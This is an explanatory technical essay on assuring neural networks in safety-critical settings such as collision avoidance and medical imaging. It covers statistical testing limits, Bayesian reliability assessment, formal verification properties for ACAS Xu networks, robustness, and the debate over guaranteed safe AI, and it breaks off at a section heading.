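# Formal verification, continuous testing and operator training for learned systems in safety-critical use

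## Setting a reliability target and what testing can show

Engineers build a learned component by fitting its behaviour to data instead of writing rules for it. Most learned components are neural networks. They now advise pilots, help clinicians read medical images and steer cars, all settings where a wrong output can kill someone. Assurance means gathering enough evidence to justify relying on such a system, both before it enters use and for as long as it stays in use. For learned components, this involves formal verification (mathematical proof about what a program does), continuous testing of the system in service, and training for the people who use it. Engineers need all three because the obvious method, running the system until its record shows that it is safe enough, can only demonstrate reliability far below what aviation demands.

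An aircraft collision avoidance system is the last protection against a mid-air collision, after flight planning and air traffic control. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), it operates mainly in the final minute before a predicted collision. It tracks nearby aircraft, warns the pilot of traffic and, if the threat grows, recommends a manoeuvre, such as a descent of at least 1,500 feet a minute. TCAS, which airliners must carry today, uses hand-written if-then rules. Its successor, ACAS X, follows a policy that its designers computed by optimising over a probabilistic model of encounters. Researchers have also built small neural networks, of about 300 neurons each, that give the advice of ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft.

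In a hospital, a network may help a radiologist read scans. It takes an image, such as a mammogram, and returns a score for how likely the image is to show cancer. The radiologist uses the image and the score to decide whether to recall the patient.

A decision aid gives a person advice, an alert or a classification and leaves the decision to that person. The scan reader is a decision aid, and so is a collision avoidance network when a pilot acts on its advice. The radiologist and the pilot are operators, the people who use or supervise the system. Each system has an operating domain, which is the stated range of conditions in which it is meant to work. The domain covers scanner models and kinds of patient for the scan reader, and aircraft types, altitudes, closing speeds and sensors for the collision avoidance network.

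### Why the assurance of ordinary code does not carry over

Developers of airborne software follow a standard called DO-178. They write down what the software must do, break each requirement into smaller ones, and trace every line of code back to a requirement. Reviewers read the code, and testers run its branches. A line that serves no requirement stands out, and somebody has to explain or delete it.

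This method fails for a neural network because the code can pass inspection, but the network's behaviour depends on stored numbers called weights. The network multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the products, puts each sum through a simple function, and repeats this over several layers. The program that does this arithmetic is short, and an inspector could trace it to requirements in an afternoon. The weights can't be traced this way. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers for many examples and adjusts all the weights to reduce the error. Nobody chooses a particular weight's value for a reason, and each weight affects many outputs, so no weight corresponds to a requirement. Levy and Perl (2026) similarly argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that DO-178C, the current version of the standard, and IEC 62304, which covers medical software, both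 presuppose an artefact that an inspector can read.

Hand-written rules also stop being transparent once there are enough of them. Katz and colleagues report that changing any part of the TCAS logic can alter collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis before approval. A reviewer can still trace a bad TCAS advisory to the rule that produced it, but can trace a network's bad output only to its whole set of weights.

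### From acceptable risk to a number

Setting a reliability target starts with judging how much harm is acceptable. Aviation regulators ask that a catastrophic failure condition arise less than once per billion flight hours, or $10^{-9}$ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from the objective that all of an aircraft's systems together cause fewer than one accident in 10 million hours. If a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, dividing that limit equally among them allows each to occur less than once per billion hours.

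Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a calculation for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over a 30-year lifetime. If a system's failure rate is one per billion hours, the fleet has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. Because an aircraft carries many such systems, Littlewood and Strigini thought it reasonable to require a rate this low, but they doubted that anyone could show that a system met the requirement.

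The reliability target for a single component depends on the other protections around it. Jet airliners now collide in mid-air about once every 650 million flight hours, according to Katz and colleagues, and that rate reflects all layers of protection combined. Suppose the rate would be one in 100 million without any on-board system. That is not far-fetched, since simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk about eightfold when only one of the two aircraft has it. A network that prevented nine of every ten of those collisions would bring the rate down to one in a billion, so it could miss one threat in ten. But the network can also turn a safe aircraft into the path of another. That error could happen on any flight with traffic nearby, without a prior failure elsewhere, so the full target of one in a billion hours applies to it.

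Designers can use the same arithmetic to set a lower reliability target for software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any additional reliability required.

The billion-hour figure, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it from the American regulator, excluded software faults. The committee behind DO-178 had looked for a way to estimate the probability of software errors, found none that it trusted, and required a disciplined development process instead of a numerical target. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its top safety level but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to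 demonstrate that way. A disciplined process could substitute for a numerical target as long as inspectors could read the code. Much of that inspection is no longer possible for a learned component, so developers have to rely more on testing.

### The rule of three

Suppose that failures arrive at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda n}$. After $n$ hours without a failure, one can ask how high the rate could be before a clean run of that length would have been a surprise. If a surprise means a chance below 5%, the limit is where

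$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ failure-free hours is about $3/n$. The rule also applies to separate trials, such as scans or encounters. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a target $r$ therefore takes about $3/r$ hours or trials without a failure.

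| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time for a fleet flying 3 million hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | under 4 days |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 1 year |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 10 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

The world's jets fly somewhat more than 75 million hours a year. Even if all of them carried the component, accumulating the hours in the last row would take about 40 years.

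A system that meets the target can also easily fail the test. If its true failure rate equals the target, it has only a 5% chance of completing the required hours without a failure. For a 75% chance, its failure rate must be about a tenth of the target. One failure during testing raises the bound from $3/n$ to roughly $4.7/n$, so the billion-hour claim then requires 4.7 billion hours.

Testing is more manageable for the scan reader. To show that the network misses fewer than one cancer in 100, a hospital needs it to catch 300 cancers in a row, which takes about 60,000 scans if five in every thousand show cancer. In practice the network will miss some, and the hospital can estimate the miss rate by counting them. The test's assumptions are a bigger problem than its length.

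### What the rule assumes

The derivation assumes that each hour is an independent trial, but sensor data are not independent. A tracker may feed a collision avoidance network nearly the same geometry many times in one encounter, so a thousand correct answers in that encounter count for closer to one trial than a thousand. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) models an assessor who has some doubt about independence. As the failure-free run grows longer, the confidence that the assessor can justify in the worst case first rises and then falls back towards zero. This is because a very long failure-free run is also what one would expect from a system that fails in clusters and is currently between them. Their earlier paper, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference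 Problems* (2025), cites results in which even small departures from independence changed the conclusion significantly.

The system must also stay the same. Developers retrain networks, sometimes often, and on a strict reading each retraining resets the count of failure-free hours to zero.

The tests must also resemble real use. A scan reader might miss 2% of cancers on one make of scanner and 10% on another. If 5% of the test images come from the second make, the measured miss rate is 2.4%. At a hospital where the second make takes 40% of the images, the miss rate will be 5.2%, even though the statistics are correct and the network hasn't changed. *CUBICS (2026)* belongs to a line of work that replaces the single overall failure rate with a separate rate for each operating situation. That removes the averaging error, but each situation then needs its own set of tests.

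Finally, somebody has to notice the failures. A collision in simulation is easy to see, but a missed cancer may surface years later or in another hospital. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on their earlier paper and granted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They argued that the doubt had shifted to whether the simulator and the program that checks the results were trustworthy. By 2020 Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, had driven over 20 million miles on public roads and simulated over 10 billion. Ten billion simulated miles without a failure would support a failure rate of three in 10 billion miles, but only for the simulated world.

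### The argument of 1993

Two papers published in 1993 explained why testing could not demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Both concerned ordinary software, but neither argument depends on how the software was developed.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. One copy of the system would have to run for over a million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. Butler and Finelli noted that test budgets rarely cover more than ten copies.

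Butler and Finelli then considered ways around the problem. One was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted such a trend to published data on six programs. In one program, the failure probability had dropped from 98% per input to under 0.1% over six bugs. According to the fitted trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take 340,000 years because the bugs that remain are the rare ones, which take longest to appear.

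Redundancy looked more promising. In this approach, three teams write the program separately and the three versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two fail together about three times in a trillion. At one execution a second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours, and a laboratory can still test the individual versions. But the calculation depends on independence, which an experiment by Knight and Leveson had already undermined. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence allows. An engineer also can't measure the dependence for the system at hand, because an acceptable rate of shared failures is too low to observe. For neural networks, training on the same data is an obvious reason to expect shared errors.

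Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems. About 16 months of testing could show that a program meets their target if it takes one input a day in use and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. A scan reader is closer to this case than a flight controller is. But Butler and Finelli added that the tester must also determine whether each answer is right. For scans, this step takes the most work.

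Littlewood and Strigini reached their conclusion from the Bayesian side, where an assessor begins with a prior (a probability for each possible failure rate) and updates it on the evidence. Take an assessor who starts out close to ignorant and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure. The chance that the system survives a further $t$ hours comes out as

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of completing a ten-hour flight is 99%, and the chance of lasting another 1,000 hours is one half. In general, a system that has run for any given time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without failing.

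A short test may add little even when the assessor already has some confidence in the system. Littlewood and Strigini considered a system that must have an even chance of lasting a million hours, after a test of only 1,000 hours. In their example, the assessor had to believe before the test that this chance was already 46%, so the test added only four percentage points. A developer's good record does not justify that prior belief either, because the same kind of reasoning leaves the next system well short of certain success. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the eleventh has an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding.

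Later writers often credited the pair with setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but the pair denied this in 2011. The limit changes with the system, the money available and the evidence that people have collected about similar systems.

### Bringing in prior evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference, the most developed reply to the 1993 argument, takes that argument as correct and tries to use other knowledge without overstating it. An assessor can seldom defend a complete prior, but may be able to defend one statement about it, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$". The method finds, among all priors consistent with that statement, the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim. If that confidence is high enough, every other prior consistent with the statement also gives enough confidence.

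For a failure-free test the worst prior is simple. It puts the stated confidence, $\theta$, on the rate $\varepsilon$ and all the rest just above the claimed bound $p$, so that the bad system is as hard as possible to tell from a good one. Each clean mile shifts the odds slightly towards the good system, and 95% confidence, which means odds of 19 to 1, takes

$$n = \frac{\ln\!\left(19\,\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)}{p-\varepsilon}$$

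miles. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that a car does no worse, the rule of three asks for 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs 69 million. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

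The saving is modest. For the aviation target, 90% confidence that the true rate is 100 times lower reduces the requirement under the same formula from 3 billion hours to about 755 million, or 250 years for the fleet in the table. At 95% prior confidence the requirement falls to zero, since the assessor already believes the claim. The argument therefore depends on the basis for $\theta$. Zhao and colleagues base it on a simple safety subsystem that backs up the learned part and that engineers can verify by conventional means. Experience with earlier versions is a weaker basis. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk (2025)* warns that even a small change to a system can alter its behaviour enough to make that experience unrepresentative.

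Zhao and colleagues calculate how many test miles a new version needs, depending on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million. If the assessor is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed starting from nothing.

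After a failure, an assessor can underestimate how much more testing is needed if the log doesn't record the kind of failure. Salako and Muhammad considered a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. In one of their scenarios, the monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions and then failed once. An assessor whose log recorded only "a failure" would require roughly 10 billion further correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. An assessor who distinguished false alarms from misses would require about 10 trillion. Under a weaker prior, which allowed that one kind of failure might never happen, no amount of further testing was enough.

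### Statistical certification before release

Levy and Perl want regulators to certify AI systems by sampling. They object that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require acceptable risk without saying how much risk is acceptable. They propose that a public authority first set a maximum failure probability and a range of disturbances within which the system must keep working. The developer or an outside body would then test the system against those published figures, which would not require access to the weights.

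The test randomly perturbs one correctly classified input many times and records the highest score the network gives to a wrong answer for each copy. If those scores follow a normal curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, the curve gives the probability that a random disturbance would change the answer. The test repeats this for a random sample of inputs, averages the results, and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can stray from the true one. The system passes if the total is below the published maximum. On the small ACAS Xu networks, where exact answers were available, the estimates were within 1% of those answers and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

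This could work well for moderate targets. With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence takes about 23,000 sampled inputs. But Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic braking system and the aviation figure of one failure in a billion hours, and for that target it needs an infeasible number of samples, as every other test does. The sample size grows with the inverse square of the margin, so a margin of one in a billion takes about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images, or some 73,000 years at a million images a second. Testing directly would take 4.6 billion trials without a failure. Assuming a normal curve doesn't solve the problem, because a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations out, where a feasible sample has no points to check the fit. In a separate check on a language model, the method estimated 94.44% where the true figure was 94.61%.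 That error is small enough for most purposes, but it is over a million times larger than the braking target.

The certificate also starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out pedestrians the network misses without any disturbance. It yields a probability per disturbance, which somebody has to convert into a rate per hour. Levy and Perl call the braking case a proof of concept and leave certifying a real deployed system to future work. The stronger half of their proposal is that an authority must publicly state the acceptable failure rate before anyone runs the test.

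### The errors that testing leaves

Three other kinds of work each address a different sort of error that feasible testing can miss. Proof addresses errors on untested inputs. If an engineer can state precisely what a network must do, for instance that it must advise a turn when an intruder is close ahead, they may be able to prove that it does so for every input in a stated set, including inputs that no feasible test would reach. The proof covers only the stated requirement.

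When a hospital buys a new scanner, the inputs to its learned system change, and a proof about the old inputs won't reveal this. Monitoring in service can detect such changes, along with faults that the requirements didn't anticipate, but only after the system has begun to make decisions about real patients. Some wrong outputs will get past both proof and monitoring and appear as an advisory in a cockpit or a reassuring score beside a scan. What happens next depends on whether the pilot or radiologist has learned when to doubt the system.

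## Stating the property to be proved

A proof about a neural network establishes a single statement, which an engineer has to write before the proving can start. The statement has the form

$$\text{for every } x \in D: \quad N(x) \in P,$$

where $N$ is the network, $D$ is a set of inputs and $P$ is a set of acceptable outputs. Engineers call such a statement a property, and the full set of properties they require of a component is its specification. A proof covers every input in $D$ but nothing outside it, and it gives no warning if the engineer chose the wrong $P$.

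A badly written property can be true of every network. Suppose an engineer wants to describe aircraft on opposite headings and requires an angle of at least 177, meaning degrees. But the network takes radians, and no angle exceeds 3.14, so $D$ is empty. A verifier, the program that searches for a proof or for an input that breaks the property, will then report success whatever the network does.

Together, the sets in a specification should also cover the whole operating domain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to show that their evidence leaves no gaps in the domain, but has no standard method for this. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose one and try it on VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises climbs and descents. They limit the altitude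 difference to 1,500 feet either way, each aircraft's vertical rate to 3,200 feet a minute and the time to closest approach to 60 seconds. Dividing these ranges into 100, 32, 32 and 60 intervals gives about 6.1 million boxes, before counting the previous advisory. Many combinations, such as a large altitude gap with only seconds left, can't lead to a conflict, and dropping them shrinks the space by roughly 60%.

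Stefani and colleagues' method then requires at least one test scenario in every remaining box. They acknowledge that a network can pass this check and still misbehave elsewhere in the box. A proof over the whole box would rule this out. Neither the tests nor the proof would cover an intruder descending at 4,000 feet a minute, which is beyond the limits and so outside every box.

### Agreement with a reference table

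The tightest kind of property specifies the right answer everywhere, which requires knowing all the answers in advance. This is the case for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose designers computed the best advisory for a grid of encounter states and stored the results in a table of over two gigabytes. That is a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained networks to reproduce the table in under three megabytes. The natural property to prove is that the network gives the same advisory as the table at every grid point.

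The table has no entries between grid points, so the engineer has to decide what counts as agreement there. One option is to accept the advisory stored at any of the surrounding points. Exact agreement may not be desirable. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues note that a network can sometimes outperform the table because its output varies continuously between the entries. The table also reproduces any mistakes in the encounter model used to build it, and a network that matches the table exactly will repeat them.

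Few learned components have such a table. Nobody has a list of the right answers for all possible mammograms.

### Rules over a region: the ACAS Xu networks

An engineer who lacks a full set of correct answers can still rule out bad ones in situations that are easy to describe. The ACAS Xu networks are the standard example. There are 45 of them, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the two speeds. It returns a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen.

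The *Reluplex* team wrote ten properties for these networks and checked each on the networks to which it applied.

| Property | Situation | Required answer | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 |
| 2 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst option | 36 |
| 3 | Intruder directly ahead and approaching | "Clear of conflict" is not the best option | 42 |
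| 4 | Intruder directly ahead, moving away but slower | "Clear of conflict" is not the best option | 42 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 |
| 6 | Intruder far enough away | Clear of conflict | 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 |
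| 10 | Intruder far away, previous advisory strong left | Clear of conflict | 1 |

In words, property 3 is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In symbols, with distance $\rho$ in feet, direction $\theta$ and relative heading $\psi$ in radians, and speeds in feet per second,

$$D = \{\,(\rho, \theta, \psi, v_{\text{own}}, v_{\text{int}}) : \; v_{\text{int}} \ge 960,\;\; v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\;\; |\theta| \le 0.06,\;\; \psi \in [3.10, \pi],\;\; \rho \in [1500, 1800]\,\},$$

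$$P = \{\,y : y_{\text{clear}} > \min(y_{\text{weak left}},\, y_{\text{weak right}},\, y_{\text{strong left}},\, y_{\text{strong right}})\,\}.$$

In the formal property, "straight ahead" means a direction within about 3.4 degrees of the nose, and "towards" means a heading within about 2.4 degrees of directly opposite. The property excludes three networks, which handle cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute, because "clear of conflict" may then be the right advice.

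When a verifier finds a counterexample, the fault may lie in the property. Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The team then judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory and so may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away. Property 8 failed because of a fault in the network, whose output differed from the table's on the counterexample input. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to fix it by retraining.

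Ten rules leave most of the operating domain unconstrained. For example, none applies to an intruder at the same altitude, 5,000 feet away on a crossing course, when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict".

Engineers can write rules of this kind for other systems with measured inputs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the test problems for an annual contest between verifiers. One problem, from Collins Aerospace, uses networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. Some of its properties require the estimate to fall in an expected range whenever the sensor readings fall in given ranges.

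### Closed-loop safety

Good advice at one moment doesn't guarantee a safe flight. At the distances and speeds in property 3, the aircraft are less than a second from meeting. A strong turn changes heading by three degrees a second, so even an instant response would move the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways, less than the wingspan of most small aeroplanes. A network can therefore satisfy property 3 everywhere without preventing a collision. Safety depends on the advice it gave earlier and on how the aircraft responded.

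A closed-loop property therefore covers the network and the vehicle together. If $s_t$ is the state of the encounter at step $t$, $f$ describes how the vehicles move, and $w_t$ stands for wind, sensor error and anything else outside the designer's control, then

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t,\, N(s_t),\, w_t),$$

and the property is that $s_t$ never enters an unsafe set, for any permitted starting state and any permitted sequence of disturbances. Single answers are left free as long as the outcome is safe. The *Reluplex* team left this step for ACAS Xu to future work.

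When a pilot carries out the advice, $f$ has to include the pilot. TCAS, the system in today's airliners, projects manoeuvres on the assumption that the pilot responds after five seconds, according to Katz and colleagues. Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, 25 seconds from their closest approach, and one is advised to descend at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. Ignoring the time needed to reach that rate, a pilot who reacts after five seconds descends 500 feet, and one who reacts after ten descends 375. If the required separation is 400 feet, the slower pilot doesn't achieve it, and a valid proof that assumes a five-second delay doesn't apply to that pilot.

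Following all possible trajectories step by step becomes harder as the time horizon grows. Another approach is to find a set of safe states from which the next step always stays in the set. A vehicle that starts in the set can then never leave it. Proving safety for all future time therefore requires proving a claim about only one step, which has the same form as any other property. In one group of problems in the 2025 competition, verifiers check such sets for nine control tasks. Each task has only two to six state variables and combines the vehicle's dynamics, the controller and the safety limits in a single network.

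Another competition problem is to determine whether a network can keep a quadrotor stable. Its designers replaced the equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, so that verifiers would have to handle only one type of neuron. A proof therefore applies to the approximation, and extending it to a quadrotor requires a bound on the difference between the two.

### Local robustness and the difficulty of perception

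An engineer can write "directly ahead" as a range of angles, but a scan reader or a car's camera system takes in pixels, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a tumour or a pedestrian. A formula that did so could replace the network. There is therefore no usable $D$ for the property one would most like to prove, that the network reports a pedestrian in every image that contains one.

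Engineers can, however, take a photograph that a person has labelled and describe the images very close to it. A network is locally robust at an image $x$, within distance $\delta$, if

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \delta \quad\text{implies}\quad \text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x).$$

The expression on the left is the largest change to any single input, so every pixel may change but none by more than $\delta$. The definition applies to any network. *Reluplex* proved that an ACAS Xu network's advice stayed the same for changes up to 0.1 at three of five arbitrary input points. At another, the smallest change that could alter the advice was between 0.025 and 0.05. A designer would have to decide how much robustness is enough at each point.

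Local robustness is a weak property because it doesn't require the answer to be right. A network that classifies a tumour as healthy satisfies the definition if it gives the same answer for all nearby images. Verification problems usually avoid this by starting from images that the network classifies correctly, but they then leave out its existing errors, as Levy and Perl's certificate does. Two image classifiers in the 2025 competition were correct on only about 60% of ordinary test images, and proving robustness around their correct answers would not change that figure.

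The neighbourhoods are also very small compared with the changes that occur when a camera is in use. Kaulen and colleagues describe MetaRoom, a set of problems in which a network has to keep recognising an indoor object while the camera moves. They give the example of a shift of 0.01 millimetres, which a robot travelling at one metre a second covers in ten microseconds, or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The images measure 32 by 56 pixels.

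The object detection problem uses a version of the YOLOv2 detector in which a much smaller network, taking images of 52 by 52 pixels, replaces the main part. The property holds if at least one predicted box still identifies the original object with enough confidence after any small change to the pixels. A network could satisfy this property and still report several pedestrians who aren't there, which in a car might cause needless emergency braking.

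These sizes partly reflect the contest's rules, which limit each set of problems to six hours of computing. The competition also includes a larger network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, whose properties cover changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. But verifying larger networks doesn't solve the problem of stating the property, because even a verifier that handled full-size images instantly would prove only that the answer is stable near each chosen photograph.

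Text raises the same difficulty. The safeNLP problems concern filters that decide, for instance, whether a user is asking a medical chatbot for advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding, which a small network then classifies. The designers took a sentence, generated variants with the same meaning, and drew the smallest box around their embeddings. The property is that the network classifies every point in the box the same way. Most points in the box correspond to no sentence that anyone has written, and the embedding of another paraphrase may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model, so the filter can still misclassify a dangerous request if the language model embeds it incorrectly.

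### Describing realistic changes with a generator

Rain, dusk or a different camera angle alters thousands of pixels at once in a coordinated way. Limits on each pixel describe such changes badly: a tight limit excludes them, and a loose one admits mostly noise. A generative model offers another description. It is a network $G$ trained to turn a few numbers $z$ into a realistic image. The engineer joins it to the network under test and requires that

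$$\text{for every } z \in Z: \quad N(G(z)) \in P.$$

The set $Z$ is a simple box with a handful of dimensions, even though the images have thousands.

One set of competition problems uses a generator network that draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its inputs are the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the property to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. In another set, adapted from a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, the inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. An engineer can state what the controller should do in terms of position and heading, but not in terms of pixels.

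The proof now depends on the generator. It covers a real image only if some $z$ in the box produces that image, or one close enough to give the same result. If the training photographs contained no wet taxiways, the generator may be unable to produce one, in which case the proof will not cover rain. The generator may also produce a vehicle at 25 metres when the input specifies 20. A network that outputs 20 would then pass, and one that correctly outputs 25 would fail.

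Checking the generator relies on statistical testing. If engineers compare it with 3,000 independent photographs from the operating domain and find a close enough match for every one, the rule of three lets them be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one image in 1,000. This evidence is useful but far weaker than a proof, and the whole argument is only as strong as this step.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

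*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed building such models for AI systems in general, including ones far more capable than a collision avoidance network. In this scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. The strongest result is an absolute proof, but a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm is also acceptable.

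The present state of AI has been compared with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. One proposal for concepts that are hard to express as a formula is to let the specification call on a trained network. An engineer could write "stay two metres from any pedestrian" in logic and use a network to identify pedestrians. This makes the rule precise enough to verify, but the network's errors carry over into the proof.

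The central objection is that formal verification moves all the difficulty into the model. As Zac Hatfield-Dodds said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches the world, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather work out directly what could go wrong. Other critics add that engineers use models of bridges to estimate failure and then correct those estimates from experience, and that no car or drone on sale comes with a proof that it will not crash. They doubt that anyone could model a human body well enough to prove a DNA sequence harmless, or measure the body's starting state even with such a model.

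Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because the system's model might be impossible for people to inspect. They concede that a model of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability.

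Defenders' stronger reply is that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it errs on the side of caution. For example, if the model allows for every pilot reaction time from zero to ten seconds and the verifier checks them all, the model does not need to predict the actual one. Defenders would also ask narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can produce any pathogen on a fixed list. A monitor would compare the model with events and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two did not match.

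To keep 400 feet of separation when the pilot takes ten seconds to respond, a collision avoidance system has to alert earlier, so it also alerts in more encounters that would have ended safely anyway. Katz and colleagues warn that needless alerts distract pilots and erode their trust in the system.

Nor does caution remove the need to know how often the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound: if the model errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a guarantee proved over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least

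$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

At one step a second and an error rate of one in a million, the guarantee has at least a 99.6% chance of holding for an hour. To support the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours, the model could err only once in 3.6 trillion steps. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that every modelling error causes a failure. Still, engineers can estimate $\varepsilon$ only by observing the real world, with the same sample-size limits that apply to testing the network itself. Centuries of physics provide much of the evidence needed for aircraft motion. Far less is available for pilots, pedestrians and camera images, so the critics have the stronger case there for now.

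### What has since been built

The main attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple directed it at first, with the aim of showing AI at work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA cancelled a planned investment in specialised AI systems for the task because, as Dalrymple explained in the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs, according to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026.

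ARIA also stopped focusing on physical systems, at least for its first demonstrations. Its *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for them and moved its main effort to cybersecurity, but let the existing projects finish. One of those projects interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. It is now working with companies to develop and test AI systems based on this work.

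Software is easier to verify because engineers can describe a program exactly. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert teams on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. The proofs covered the onboard software, not how the helicopter flew. Ammann's plan lists aircraft flight dynamics and medical-device controllers among the possible applications once the tools have matured.

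## Proving a property of a neural network

A verifier checks whether every input in $D$ gives an output in $P$. It can return a proof, a counterexample (an input in $D$ whose output is outside $P$) or no answer, usually because it has run out of time.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property. A tool can have either quality without the other. A program that answered "unknown" to every question would be sound but useless. SobolBox, which samples inputs and looks for extreme outputs, can be useful but is not sound, and Kaulen and colleagues list its positive verdicts as "high-confidence" only. Soundness matters more for safety because an unsound verifier may approve a dangerous network, while an incomplete one may fail to approve a good one.

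Most of the networks that verifiers handle use a function called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

Each neuron outputs its weighted sum $z$ if $z$ is positive, and zero otherwise. If every neuron's $z$ kept the same sign across $D$, the network would reduce to a single linear formula there, and finding its largest value would be easy. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, whose $z$ is positive for some inputs in $D$ and negative for others.

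### A network small enough to verify by hand

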